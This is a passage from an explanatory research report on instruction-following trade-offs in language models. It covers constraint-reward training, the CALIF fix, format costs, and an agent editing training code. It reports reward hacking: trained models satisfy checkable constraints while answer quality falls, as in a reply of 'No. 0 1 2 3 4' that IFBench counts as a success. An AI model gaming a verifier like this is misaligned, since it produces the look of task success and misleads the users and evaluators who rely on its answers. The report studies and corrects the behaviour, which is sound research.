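| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and preference | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference reward prevented most of the loss in general quality, but the model kept only about a quarter of its gain on IFBench and less than half of its gain on IFEval. Some abilities also declined much more than others. When constraints were the only reward, accuracy on school maths fell by only 1.1 points.

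### Later work on quality and constraints

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found similar behaviour in much newer models. Three AI judges rated from 1 to 10 how well answers to IFBench prompts dealt with the original request. Models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00 even though IFBench counts it as a success.

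They then trained small models in five set-ups, with either the constraint reward alone or a modified reward called CALIF, which works as follows:

1. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them.
2. The original model calculates how probable each answer is, per token, as a reply to the request alone. These two values set a lower and an upper limit.
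3. During training, an answer whose probability falls between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the lower limit gets only the constraint reward, and an answer above the upper limit gets nothing.

The lower limit withholds the bonus from improbable answers, such as a string of keywords in reply to a question about flower prices. The upper limit discourages repetition, which is easy for models to predict. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded high probability directly, one model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

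The table averages the five set-ups. The last column is the joint pass rate on the complex requests in AdvancedIF, whose criteria cover both constraints and the quality of the answer.

| Training | IFBench constraints (%) | Quality (1–10) | All AdvancedIF criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.0 | 4.51 | 28.3 |
| Constraints only | 44.9 | 2.96 | 27.6 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 | 31.8 |

Training on constraints alone gave the best IFBench score but slightly lowered the joint rate on AdvancedIF. CALIF raised that joint rate in all five set-ups.

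The strongest evidence for the priority explanation comes from IFBench prompts on which a model met the constraints both before and after training. Training on constraints alone, with a reward that omitted quality, lowered the quality of these answers by 1.26 points on average, while CALIF left it unchanged. The models had already met the same constraints with better answers before training, so an inability to do both can't explain the loss.

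Much of the trade-off was also avoidable. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model could preserve quality too, but it raised the smallest model's constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%. CALIF raised it to 28.8% with about the same quality.

### When doing both at once is too hard

The evidence for inability is stronger when a model has to reason and produce a strict format at the same time. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six openly available models became less accurate on average. Most of the loss appeared when the prompt only asked for a format, without software forcing the model to use it. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy.

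*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that forcing a model to produce JSON can reduce its accuracy more than asking for it does. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while using software that blocked invalid tokens lowered the accuracy of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25.3 points.

Fan also found that models did better when they reasoned in prose before writing JSON. Haiku 4.5 recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. The inability explanation predicts this, but the result also fits the priority explanation, because a model can't prioritize the format while it is working without one.

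Haiku's loss came largely from running out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the token limit, so it is better evidence that solving a task while following constraints is difficult.

More capable models often lose little accuracy when they have to follow a format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89% of Fan's hard problems with or without JSON. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found almost no loss in three recent proprietary models when the prompt only asked for a format. One of them was Haiku 4.5, the model that lost 36 points in Fan's test, so the loss depends on the details of the format and the token limit.

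Models can also combine some demands better when a prompt suggests how. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, had a model write extra instructions to reconcile constraints that seemed to conflict. For a text that had to be comprehensive but under 200 words, the extra instruction was to use sections with bullet points for key details. Their method reduced violations by 39% without training. A fixed inability to meet the constraints can't explain the failures the method prevented. The result is also evidence against the idea that extra text is harmful in itself, since the method made the prompts longer.

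A direct test would sample many answers to each constrained prompt and to a reworded prompt of the same length without the constraints. If the two prompts gave equally accurate answers, the constraints themselves would not be reducing accuracy. If the constraints did lower accuracy, and almost no sampled answer was both correct and within the constraints, that would suggest the model is unable to do both. If many sampled answers did both, but the model usually gave less accurate ones that met the constraints, that would suggest it wrongly prioritises the constraints over accuracy.

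### Describing a trade-off or measuring it

Qi and colleagues' instruction to put the task first barely helped. In *ConflictGuide*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in automated research, where an AI agent repeatedly edits another model's training code and keeps the edits that improve a score. They compared telling the agent about a trade-off with measuring how each edit affected both objectives.

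The agent was trying to improve small specialised models, not chatbots. One classifies images and has to be accurate on familiar kinds of image but uncertain about unfamiliar ones. For most of the models, the agent first made 100 attempts with only the main score as feedback, then 100 more with either the same feedback or the main score plus measurements of the two competing behaviours.

With the measurements, the share of edits that improved both behaviours rose from 7.2% to 13.1%, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%. The next table shows results from one round of the search, giving the image classifier's average penalty for inaccurate predictions on familiar images (lower is better).

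| Feedback in addition to the main score | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.178 |
| A description of the trade-off | 1.196 |
| Other performance metrics | 0.892 |
| Measurements of both behaviours | 1.038 |
| The same measurements, also used to decide which edits to keep | 0.846 |

Telling the agent about the trade-off didn't help, but measuring it did. The measurements beat the other metrics only when they also influenced which edits were kept, so the benefit didn't come from the information alone. On a second model, which classifies items in a network, the full method again did best, but its lead was small compared with the variation between data splits.

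When the agent saw the measurements also mattered. For a model that predicts fluid flow, showing the agent measurements from the first attempt onward led it to concentrate on one kind of edit, and the final model was slightly worse than the original. When the agent saw the measurements only after 100 attempts, it reduced the error by 25%, compared with 17% when it saw only the main score.
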